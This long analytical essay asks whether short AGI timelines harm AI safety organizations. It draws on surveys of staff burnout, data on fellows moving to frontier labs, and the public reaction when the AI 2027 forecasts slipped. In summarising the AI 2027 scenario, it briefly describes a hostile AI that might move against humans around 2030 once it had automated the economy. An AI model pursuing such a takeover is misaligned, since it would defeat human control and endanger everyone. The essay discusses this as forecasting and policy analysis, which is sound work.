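Of the harms that defenders list, burnout seems the most likely to fall on the organization that spread the alarm, because a nonprofit will notice exhausted employees more readily than the loss of a researcher it would have hired in 2033. There is some evidence that safety staff are under strain, but it is much harder to show that short timelines are the cause.

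### What the 2026 survey measured

The figures people usually quote come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological self-improvement tools. The fullest public account of the results seems to be a podcast interview that its founder, Spencer Greenberg, gave for 80,000 Hours. Respondents picked the psychological challenges they had faced in their work from a list, and the median respondent picked six.

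| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said these problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have major depression or generalized anxiety disorder.

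These figures are not for AI safety staff alone. Some respondents worked on animal welfare and other causes, and Greenberg did not say how many worked on AI. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed him, put the total number of respondents at about 80. The number who answered each question varied from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

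Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Clearer Thinking appears to have recruited through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum to a survey about the psychological challenges of high-impact work. People who were losing sleep had more reason to respond. If 30% of the people who saw the invitation had considered cutting back or leaving, and they were twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up 46% of respondents, almost exactly what Greenberg found. The survey could also have missed people who had burned out and left. The invitation welcomed people who had left this kind of work, but those who had burned out were probably less likely to be reading the forum.

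Other surveys are inconclusive. A larger 2022 survey asked people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, how their involvement had affected their mental health. Most reported a neutral or good effect, but the survey probably missed people who had left after a bad experience. A survey in Australia and New Zealand covered only AI safety and had 37 respondents, of whom 17 worked in the field and 20 hoped to. About 83% had at least sometimes felt emotions such as self-doubt or fear of failure while pursuing that career.

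### Why the work might be stressful

Short timelines could wear people down directly. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told 80,000 Hours that some of their clients live in a constant low-grade state of emergency. They check the news compulsively and feel they can't slow down because so little time is left. An interview or blog post with an earlier date for AGI can set this off.

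Greenberg suspects that the checking prolongs the fear. He has a friend who is afraid of flying and studies the weather before every trip, cancelling if it looks doubtful. The friend flies regularly but never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe if he checks the weather. An employee who reads every new timeline forecast may be doing something similar, and because forecasts change every few months, she often has a new one to check.

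Some of the strain would exist no matter when people expected AGI. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work ever seems enough. Someone trying to end factory farming could say the same without facing a deadline. A program manager in AI safety has suggested that people burn out even when they don't work especially long hours, because it is hard to justify stopping when they think their work reduces the risk of extinction. Expecting AGI in 2045 instead of 2028 would make a free weekend easier to justify, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

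*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* blames burnout in the field on a lack of hope. Many of the writer's acquaintances in the field took weeks or months off and came back with exactly the same problem, which suggests that overwork wasn't the cause. The writer thinks people become miserable when they don't expect their work to succeed and do expect to die if it fails. The survey only partly supports this, since 59% of respondents reported burnout but only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those with burnout didn't report hopelessness. Where hopelessness is the cause, short timelines can contribute to it, because a research program that needs ten years looks futile to someone who expects AGI in three.

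Several respondents said that their anxiety fell once they started working on AI safety, and a couple complained that the survey didn't let them report that the work had improved their mental health. They were apparently already frightened before any safety organization employed them.

Job insecurity may explain much of the rest. Many newcomers to AI safety move between programs that last a few months and have to keep applying for the next one. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their most serious obstacle. We would expect people looking for work to doubt themselves regardless of when they think AGI will arrive.

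One reader of the 2026 results thought they looked much like ordinary early-career academic life, with long hours, competition for status and poor boundaries between work and home. The reader warned people in AI safety to be wary of blaming burnout on the importance of their work, because that explanation flatters them. However, the reader relied on academic figures that a chatbot had collected. One came from an international survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% of whom had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. That is close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey, though his question also included people who had only thought of cutting back. The reader also made looser comparisons, such as between the share of doctoral students with clinically significant symptoms of depression and the 29% of Greenberg's respondents who had selected "hopelessness or depression"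 from a list.

Another reader replied that academics face bad pay and a shortage of jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar figures would suggest that AI safety adds some strain of its own. But the field's funding doesn't help someone whose fellowship is ending and who has nothing arranged afterward.

Measuring how much short timelines add to burnout would require comparing people who do similar work under similar conditions but expect AGI at different times. Greenberg reported no such comparison, and the readers who debated his results didn't cite one. If his team recorded each respondent's cause, the animal welfare staff could serve as a rough control group, since they also face enormous stakes but have no deadline. With about 40 people in each group, though, only a gap of more than about 20 points would be distinguishable from chance. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group programs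 based on cognitive behavioural therapy, opened a separate survey of effective altruists in February 2026 and promised to publish the results. These will help here only if respondents were asked when they expect AGI.

### Lost work, turnover and bad plans

Someone who publicized Greenberg's survey asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, how much work the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The model estimated 6% to 7%, with an 80% interval of roughly 3% to 13%. The person only skimmed the model's reasoning but found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the true loss was larger. If this rough guess of 6% to 7% is right, an organization with 20 employees loses the work of about 1.3 of them. If the whole loss fell on the 52% who reported at least moderate harm, each of them would lose about five hours in a 40-hour week.

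Organizations also lose people entirely. One person joined a summer residency for AI safety already well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and stepped back from some existing safety work too. Another resident, who described the case, didn't think workload alone explained it. AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the residency took place, often share houses, lunches and parties as well as offices, so they have few places to think about anything else.

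A permanent sense of emergency can make an organization worse at ordinary work. Several people at the same residency had trouble with senior colleagues, some of them excellent in a crisis, who gave unclear instructions or forgot tasks that weren't urgent. When everything seems urgent, writing clear instructions can seem unimportant, and a junior colleague may spend a week confused about what to do.

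Urgency can also distort an organization's plans. An organizer at PauseAI US has described people who join the campaign and then grow frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They hope instead for a viral tweet or video, which one person can make in a few days. Some told the organizer that a strategy lasting several years meant not taking the danger seriously. When someone asked whether nobody should work on the possibility that AGI arrives very soon, the organizer doubted that the frustrated members were really working on it, since they seemed to be panicking and talking themselves out of anything that took time. This criticism may be fair to the people hoping for a viral video, but a group that expects AGI in three years is sensible to choose a two-year project over a six-year one.

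The organizer also suspects that some people repeat "three years" to themselves to get through the work, because they only have to keep going until then. If so, exhaustion can make people believe in short timelines. Even if a survey found more burnout among people with short timelines, we would not know which came first.

In the discussion of *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) noted that people often decide badly when rushed and that con artists take advantage of this. She suspected that claims of emergency spread partly because they come with pressure to pass them on at once, before anyone has examined them properly. She therefore advised extra caution when people are asked to burn themselves out in ways that benefit the message or those who spread it. Her warning resembles the charge against safety organizations, but she was writing about claims of emergency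 in general and did not say that any particular one was false.

Staff burnout harms an employer, but that harm is unlikely to deter an organization from deliberately exaggerating how soon advanced AI will arrive. Senior staff at such an organization know the real forecast, so the public one gives them no reason to overwork. The staff most likely to exhaust themselves over an early date work for groups that believe it. Volunteers and new recruits at an organization that exaggerates may also overwork, because they may know only the public date.

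### When urgency pays the employer

Fear and guilt do motivate people to work. Greenberg said that harsh self-criticism often makes high achievers perform, though it does them great psychological harm and may not work for long. Therapists also told 80,000 Hours that many people feel a kind of high when they first become convinced of these dangers, because they have learned something important and have a chance to act on it. An organization that hires them at that stage gets their most enthusiastic work.

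A commenter on the estimate of 6% to 7% argued that people across the field feel stressed because they believe the stakes are enormous, but that this belief is also why they change careers and work so hard. The estimate includes the work lost to stress but not the work gained from the belief.

Whether the employer gains overall depends largely on how easily it can replace people. Suppose urgency makes an employee work 45 hours a week instead of 40, equally well, but she burns out and leaves after two years instead of five. Her employer gains an eighth of a year's work every year, but it has to fill her position every two years instead of every five, which adds 0.3 departures a year on average. The employer breaks even if it loses about five months of work with each departure.

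Losing a writer or an event organizer would probably set an organization back less than five months, especially if its warnings keep bringing in applicants. Research leads are scarce, so losing one could set it back far more. If the employer sincerely expects AGI within two years, it won't count a later departure as a loss.

People can work hard on AI safety without burning out. One reader of Salamon thought many people needed to hear something closer to the opposite of her warning, because they were asking too little of themselves and could do good work on AI while still living a full life. A sense of urgency might benefit such people and their employers.

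### What staff give up

Someone who burns out may have made sacrifices she can't undo, even if her employer can replace her. Greenberg said that constant alarm harms the body as well as the mind, and can disturb digestion. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout with procrastination. Rest should help, but Salamon had heard from people who set aside days to spend with friends and found they could no longer enjoy that time.

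Relationships suffer as well. Therapists told 80,000 Hours that their clients often feel isolated because relatives and friends think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. Some clients could also no longer relate well to some of their closest friends because of disagreements within the field, such as whether superintelligent AI is two years away or 20. These disagreements probably strain friendships because people think a friend's mistake might help cause a catastrophe.

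Some people put off having children. Around 2016, Salamon badly wanted to try for a child, but thought that short timelines and her own ability to contribute to AI safety meant she probably shouldn't. She decided to wait, hoping to have one after advanced AI had transformed the world. She consulted people who understood the psychology involved, and most of them thought her decision was sound, both then and a few years later. Later, she fell into what she called "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. She attributes this partly to the decision, though she says the connection was very hard to see from the inside. This is one person's interpretation of her own life, but it suggests how a survey could miss the harm, since a few years after the decision both she and the people around her thought it had worked.

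The therapists' clients also find it hard to make decisions about retirement savings, partly because they don't know how much time is left. Neither Greenberg nor Rodriguez reported how many had stopped saving. Suppose a 27-year-old decides she won't need a pension and spends the $5,000 a year she would have put into one. Five years later AGI hasn't arrived, and she starts saving again. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, the missing contributions would have grown to about $152,000 by age 67. If AGI makes savings irrelevant before then, she will have been right to spend the $25,000 while she was young. Her employer loses nothing in either case, and if it matches staff contributions, it keeps the money it would have paid in.

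## Whether short timelines move safety talent into frontier labs

Someone at a safety nonprofit who expects AGI in two years may decide that she could do more to make it safe by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, if she thinks one of them is about to build it. Defenders of safety organizations count this among the harms that should discourage those organizations from exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive, since a group that keeps saying time is short could persuade its own staff to leave.

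### The case for working inside a lab

The argument depends on who is ahead when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help.

| AI does all AI research by the end of | Who is probably ahead | Likely conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American labs | Much like today, with no binding international agreements on the most powerful AI |
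| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, possibly a Chinese one | AI has spread through the economy for a decade, and today's leaders may have fallen behind |
| 2045 | The United States or China, with about equal chances | The safety field has had 20 more years to learn and raise money |

If the 2027 scenario is right, governments have little time to pass laws, and employees of existing companies will make most of the decisions about how to train and test the system. Forethought concludes that investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if timelines are short. The same reasoning applies to careers. If timelines are longer, a researcher who joins a lab in 2027 could find in 2035 that a competitor has overtaken it, and that she has spent eight years gaining influence in a company that matters less than she expected.

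Forethought agrees that fewer people are preparing for an early AGI and that it would be riskier, but thinks these usual reasons for concentrating on it leave out a lot. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. At that rate it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027, and a better understanding of the problem. The world would also have more time to prepare for dangers other than takeover, such as a few people using AI to seize power. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. The 2045 scenario does worse than the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

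If a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that people who already know the field well and can start immediately meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Forethought describes its note as rough and isn't very confident in its methods. But if Forethought is right, it could be reasonable for a nonprofit's best researcher to leave for a lab to prepare for 2027 and for its main donor to build up the nonprofit for 2035.

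An example with invented numbers shows how the forecast could change her choice. Suppose she would reduce the risk of takeover twice as much at a lab as at a nonprofit in the 2027 scenario, but only half as much in the 2035 scenario. If we ignore other dates and count a success in 2035 as worth 40% more, she should choose the lab once she gives the 2027 scenario more than a 41% chance. In January 2026 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, cited a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, and with that forecast she would stay at the nonprofit. She would leave for the lab if she believed the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who by November all expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027.

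The decision is easier to reverse than the example assumes, since she could spend two years at a lab and return to the nonprofit if the predicted AI advances had not arrived by the end of 2027. That makes the lab a more attractive choice, but it also means the nonprofit's loss might be temporary.

### Where fellows go

Training programs publish most of the available figures on safety careers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows passed through MATS in four years, that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. A safety researcher at Anthropic presumably counts towards the 80%, so the figure doesn't show how many fellows went to labs.

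*Where do AI safety fellows go* covers more programs, using the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including 218 from MATS. About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When a reader asked how many had gone to frontier labs, the author estimated that around 30, or 4.5%, worked there outside the safety teams.

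That leaves out the fellows who joined the labs' safety teams, who matter most for this question. We can only put an upper limit on their share. If 80% of alumni work in safety and more than half of those are at nonprofits, fewer than 40% of alumni can be on a lab's safety team. The true share must be well below that, since the safety alumni outside nonprofits also include people at universities, government institutes and start-ups.

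The author asked readers to treat the 80% as a rough indication. The work was quick and relied on AI tools and personal judgment about who counted as working in safety. It included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. One reader noted that MATS claimed about twice as many alumni as the author had found, and suspected that those who had left the field were less likely to list the program. If only half of the missing MATS alumni still worked in safety, the true figure for MATS would be about 65%.

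*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that many of 18 fellows who had continued their research after the main program lacked settled jobs. In December 2024, six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs, three had no job, and only one was at a technical safety organization. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

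An earlier MATS analysis of its alumni found 49% working on making AI safe or controllable, 29% researching the same problems independently, and 1.4% working on capabilities (making AI more powerful). Someone at MATS later said that alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. That suggests the share working on capabilities had grown, though the two figures may be based on different definitions.

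None of these sources compares fellows who expected AGI soon with fellows who didn't. They suggest that most fellows stay in the field and that nonprofits employ more of them than labs do, which is evidence against a mass move to the labs. But the data on the nine fellowships predate the shorter forecasts of late 2026.

### Movement in both directions

Nobody appears to have published a count of people who moved between safety nonprofits, government institutes and frontier labs in 2026. The best substitute may be how fast each kind of employer is growing. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling.

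Suppose Anthropic's team and FAR.AI had each started the year with 20 people and nobody left. Anthropic's team would have hired 40 people and FAR.AI 20. Two-thirds of the recruits would have gone to the lab, even if none of them had any opinion about when AGI would arrive. So a rise in the share of safety researchers who work at labs wouldn't show that short timelines had persuaded anyone to move.

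Some well-known people have moved out of the labs. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR began as a project of his nonprofit, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, according to Transformer. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, spent five years at OpenAI. These examples show that nonprofits recruit from labs, but a few well-known cases don't establish whether more people move into labs or out of them.

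### Other reasons to join a lab

Labs attracted safety researchers long before anyone expected AGI in 2027. In the early 2010s, people who wanted to make highly intelligent AI safe went to organizations such as DeepMind, which offered more resources, prestige and time for research than universities could. Hilton joined OpenAI in 2018, when short timelines usually meant 10 or 20 years.

Computing power is one attraction of frontier labs. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Access to models is another, because the labs keep their best systems closed to outsiders. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. But some lab employees reported having little more access than academics.

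Some safety work is possible only inside frontier labs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who distinguished research on new safety methods from building those methods into a commercial product, where a model must become less harmful without getting worse at coding or following instructions. People can learn to do the product work only inside a frontier lab. However, the labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so people leaving nonprofits are less likely to move into them.

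Pay also matters. The average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee. Nonprofits presumably pay something in between, so their staff could expect a raise from moving to a lab, whatever they believed about AGI.

There may also be too few nonprofit jobs. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time staff at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, though it probably missed many. People who run training programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. Even if every nonprofit doubled in size, as FAR.AI is doing, there would be about one new job for every two fellows.

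One researcher thought it was reasonable for many MATS scholars to want to work at labs, given what they had studied. About 44% had worked on interpretability, and Anthropic had one of the best interpretability teams. Another 17% had worked on supervising or controlling AI systems. The nonprofit Redwood Research was doing good work on control but, as far as the researcher knew, wasn't hiring.

Fellowships also introduce people to labs. Kidd said that safety employers want a reference from someone they trust, and MATS's mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A fellow who spends 12 weeks working for one of these lab mentors will leave with a good reference at that company and perhaps none at a nonprofit. This would happen even if MATS never mentioned timelines. Kidd says little about dates in public and compares MATS to an index fund because it backs many approaches.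 He plans around a median of about 2033 but pays extra attention to earlier dates.

Short timelines could make some of these attractions stronger. Access to today's best models matters more to a researcher who thinks the next generation will be AGI. To isolate the effect of timelines, someone could ask people who had offers from both a lab and a nonprofit which they chose, and whether they would have chosen differently if they had expected AGI in 2045. Without that evidence, the simplest explanation for most moves to labs is that the labs have more jobs, money and computing power.

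### Who pays when a researcher leaves

A nonprofit that loses a researcher to a lab immediately loses her work and whatever it spent on training her. If she supervised junior colleagues, it may also have to leave some junior posts empty. MATS's interviewees said that a shortage of people experienced enough to supervise others was a major limit on hiring, even for organizations with money.

Unlike most of the harms considered so far, losing staff to a frontier lab immediately hurts a particular organization, and its director will notice. The argument defending safety organizations is therefore stronger here than for doctorates. It is strongest for a small research nonprofit with a few senior staff whom the labs would like to hire.

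The groups that warn most loudly about short timelines are often advocacy organizations rather than research nonprofits. PauseAI wants frontier development to stop, so people who share its aims are unlikely to want a job at OpenAI, and OpenAI is unlikely to recruit protest organizers. But if PauseAI's warnings convince a researcher at FAR.AI that AGI is two years away, she may leave FAR.AI for a lab. Research nonprofits have good reason to be careful with their own messaging, but they can't do much about the messaging of other groups.

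A training program is in a different position because it doesn't expect to employ its fellows. When a MATS alumnus joins Anthropic, MATS loses no staff, and the placement may help it attract applicants. Donors fund the training, which in the summer of 2026 could include a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing, meals and travel for each fellow. If a fellow then joins a lab, donors have paid at least part of the cost of training an employee for a company that could easily have afforded it.

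A philanthropist who expects today's labs to build AGI might gladly spend $27,000 to put another careful person inside one of them. One defender of training programs illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the graduates are making AI more powerful.

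But donors don't ultimately care about the ratio. Another participant in that discussion argued that much safety work makes current systems reliable enough to sell without solving the harder problem of controlling far more capable ones. If so, some of the people counted as working on safety are helping the labs move faster. Someone else thought the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could be seen as a result of efforts to interest people in existential risk, in which case those efforts had probably done more harm than good. Someone replied that anyone who blames the safety movement for the labs must also credit it with making the danger widely known.

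### Whether safety staff change the labs

A nonprofit that wants safer labs can count a departure to Anthropic as a success only if the person who leaves makes some difference there. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That is about as many people as worked full-time at self-described safety organizations, according to the 2025 estimate. The letter suggests that more than a thousand people inside the companies are now concerned about the speed of AI development.

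It is much less clear that safety organizations are responsible. If the dataset of 647 fellows covered a third to a half of the alumni of those nine programs, the programs had about 1,300 to 1,900 alumni in total. Even if a quarter of them worked at AI companies and all of those signed, they would account for fewer than half of the signatures. Most signatories probably joined for ordinary reasons and became worried later, or were worried all along and never did a fellowship.

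The letter is also ambiguous evidence that the employees had influence. Employees who could already set the pace of development would have had little need to write one. But a company may find it harder to dismiss a complaint from people it depends on than one from a nonprofit, and nobody could have collected those signatures if everyone with such worries had refused to work at a lab. To learn whether sending people into labs helped, we would want to know whether former nonprofit staff were more likely to sign than colleagues in similar jobs, and how the companies responded.

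Resignations suggest that influence inside a lab can disappear quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future AGI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the main team doing this work, resigned that May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, though some members who stayed continued similar work elsewhere in the company. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its safety record.

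Kokotajlo, who had left in April, is not a neutral observer and couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but he described two ways a safety researcher can lose influence while keeping her job. First, he said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. A former OpenAI employee described the same thing to Transformer, and said it discouraged people from even starting some projects. Second, Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a lab depends on what most people there think and on what they gain by thinking it. A worried researcher whom a nonprofit sends to a lab may therefore be less worried after two years without having changed the lab.

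Short timelines seem to have been part of the reason people left OpenAI. Kokotajlo thought the company was "fairly close" to developing AGI and wasn't ready for it, and he suspected that many of his former colleagues agreed. Expecting AGI soon can persuade someone to join a lab because she thinks the important decisions will be made there, but it can also persuade her to quit if she concludes that she can't affect those decisions. Whether someone joins or leaves depends on how much she trusts the company as well as on when she expects AGI.

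Those who leave don't necessarily go to nonprofits. After resigning, Leike moved to another lab, Anthropic, where he now helps lead alignment science. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he didn't regret joining OpenAI, where he had learned a lot and probably done some good, though he wished he had left sooner. He went on to run the AI Futures Project, bringing about two years of frontier-lab experience that OpenAI had paid for.

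## What happens to organizations when predicted dates pass

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, whose title contains the most famous date in AI safety. It can't yet show how a failed date damages the people behind it, because 2027 has not begun. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said in late 2025 that their date was slipping, then moved their forecasts earlier again in 2026. The reaction to that delay is the best evidence we have, though it can't tell us what would happen if 2027 passed without the predicted events.

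### The scenario and its revisions

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. AI takes over much of its routine coding in early 2026. By March 2027 its AI systems can do everything its best programmers can, faster and more cheaply, and they speed up research so much that the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. Astral Codex Ten said at the launch that a hostile AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the AI stayed under control, power would pass to fewer than a hundred technology executives and US officials.

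A reader who remembers only the scenario's title may criticize it for the wrong reason. If no company has superintelligence on 1 January 2028, events will have departed from the scenario, but it won't be wrong just because everyone is still alive.

The AI Futures Project has published its two lead forecasters' past median dates for AGI, meaning its Top-Expert-Dominating AI milestone. Both medians moved by about a year and a half in April 2026, and the last row of the table subtracts that amount.

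| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Over the whole period, Kokotajlo's predicted date doesn't seem to have kept moving later. In November 2020 he gave even odds that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030, a slightly different event from AGI. More than five years later, his AGI median was about a year earlier than 2030. But someone who started following him in January 2025, when he still said 2027, would have seen the date move more than three years later over the next twelve months.

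Lifland's dates moved much further. In 2021 he was discounting what he heard from AI safety people because he thought the field attracted those who already expected AGI soon. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Critics of the field worry about this kind of influence.

The moves towards later dates had more specific causes. By February 2025 Kokotajlo had accepted an argument, which Lifland was developing with Nikola Jurković, that AI could do well on benchmarks and still have a lot to learn before replacing engineers. That summer an outside critic published a long attack on the mathematics of the project's timelines model. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors, accepted some of the criticism and promised changes. In July Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033,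 partly because of corrections to the model and partly because a METR experiment had found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

By April 2026 the evidence instead favored earlier dates. METR had measured faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and new models were keeping up with that trend. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo now expected task length to double every 4 months, instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one. His median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

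The scenario also made many smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

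Lifland and colleagues also listed some clear misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government pulls the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power, which hasn't happened as far as they know. OpenBrain is secure against the best cybercriminals by then, but they think Anthropic and OpenAI are not. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they chose to measure this showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better one.

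Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be lenient without noticing. In the August review, the forecasters left out older predictions about 2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, which made their score on that measure hard to interpret. Naam, using OpenAI's data, found that reality was much further behind the scenario than the review did.

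### The reaction to the delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus announced that the doomsday had been postponed. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, noticed the change and was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

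This account of Krishnan's complaint comes from Marcus, who had been attacking *AI 2027* since its publication. But the complaint makes sense if officials had taken the scenario seriously, and Vice President Vance had mentioned it by name. Marcus thought the White House took its ideas from podcasters who had accepted the scenario with very little dissent, and that the country had built its AI policy around a fantasy.

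Marcus also wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was roughly fair in November, when Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but it was out of date by April. Marcus added that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, so his prediction also has a deadline, January 2029.

If Krishnan did lose faith in people who warn about AI, we don't know which of them he stopped listening to, or whether he had listened to them before. He was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and an official who already favoured rapid development may have welcomed the delay as proof that he was right. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that he would leave at the end of June but gave no reason. The one official known to have complained about *AI 2027* therefore left the White House six months before 2027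 began, which suggests that officials may leave before an organization's reputation with them matters.

Newspapers took up the story in January 2026, after the project released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo and his colleagues as backpedaling and joked about the end of the human race.

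The project objected that several articles had wrongly described it as confident about 2027. Some had also mistaken the default display on its website, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's own view. The project accepted some of the blame and changed the display. It had also been slow to make its doubts prominent. The scenario's website first mentioned that the authors' medians were later than 2027 in a footnote to the opening sentence. After complaints, the authors attached the note to the title, and Kokotajlo admitted that they could have put it in the main text. By January 2026 they had added a paragraph to the foreword.

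### The project after the delay

Nobody appears to have published the project's income from before and after the delay, so we can't tell whether the delay affected donations. The project kept working, and in July 2026 it released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it described as the least bad plan it knew of.

The project's audience doesn't seem to have shrunk. On its blog, the new forecasting model had 188 likes by late November 2026, and *Plan A* had 200, the most of any post since the delay. Likes are a weak measure, because they don't show how many readers gave up on the project in November 2025. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, had Kokotajlo back on its podcast to discuss *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to be very open about their AI research.

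Officials kept listening too. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, ten months after he announced the delay. An organization that had lost its standing in Washington would not normally be invited to testify.

This doesn't show that a failed date is harmless. By September the forecasts had moved earlier again and AI was improving quickly, so a senator had good reason to think Kokotajlo had been roughly right. If progress had stalled in early 2026, the same senator might not have wanted to hear from him.

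Effects on organizations that had given no date are even harder to find. eWeek's article about the delay quoted Henry Papadatos, who runs the French safety nonprofit SaferAI, and Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, and didn't hold the 2027 date against either of them. Murray explained why the scenario was unlikely to happen so soon, so the delay gave at least one other person who worries about AI a chance to sound measured. In September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), Senator Sanders arranged for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators from both parties. But officials and reporters chose to hear these people, and nobody has counted the groups that didn't get a meeting.

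One possible reading of this record is that people forget failed dates and remember successful ones. The eWeek article that reported the delay also said Kokotajlo had earned his influence with a 2021 blog post that anticipated the rise of chatbots. It didn't mention that three years before that post he expected AGI around 2070. The prediction about China in mid-2026 didn't come true, and its own authors were the ones who pointed this out.

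On the second reading, each failed prediction strengthens the impression that AI safety people raise false alarms, and opponents keep a record of the failures even if everyone else forgets. Marcus and Krishnan fit this reading. Both readings can be true of different audiences. People who already fear AI will forgive a forecaster who was two years out, while people who want to dismiss the danger will keep quoting him. Undecided people probably matter most to a safety organization, and we know least about them.

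### Accusations before any date had passed

Critics were accusing AI safety advocates of crying wolf before *AI 2027* was published. In December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel that the advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because new systems kept appearing and the world had not ended. A month later, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for the false predictions that such accusations seemed to refer to.

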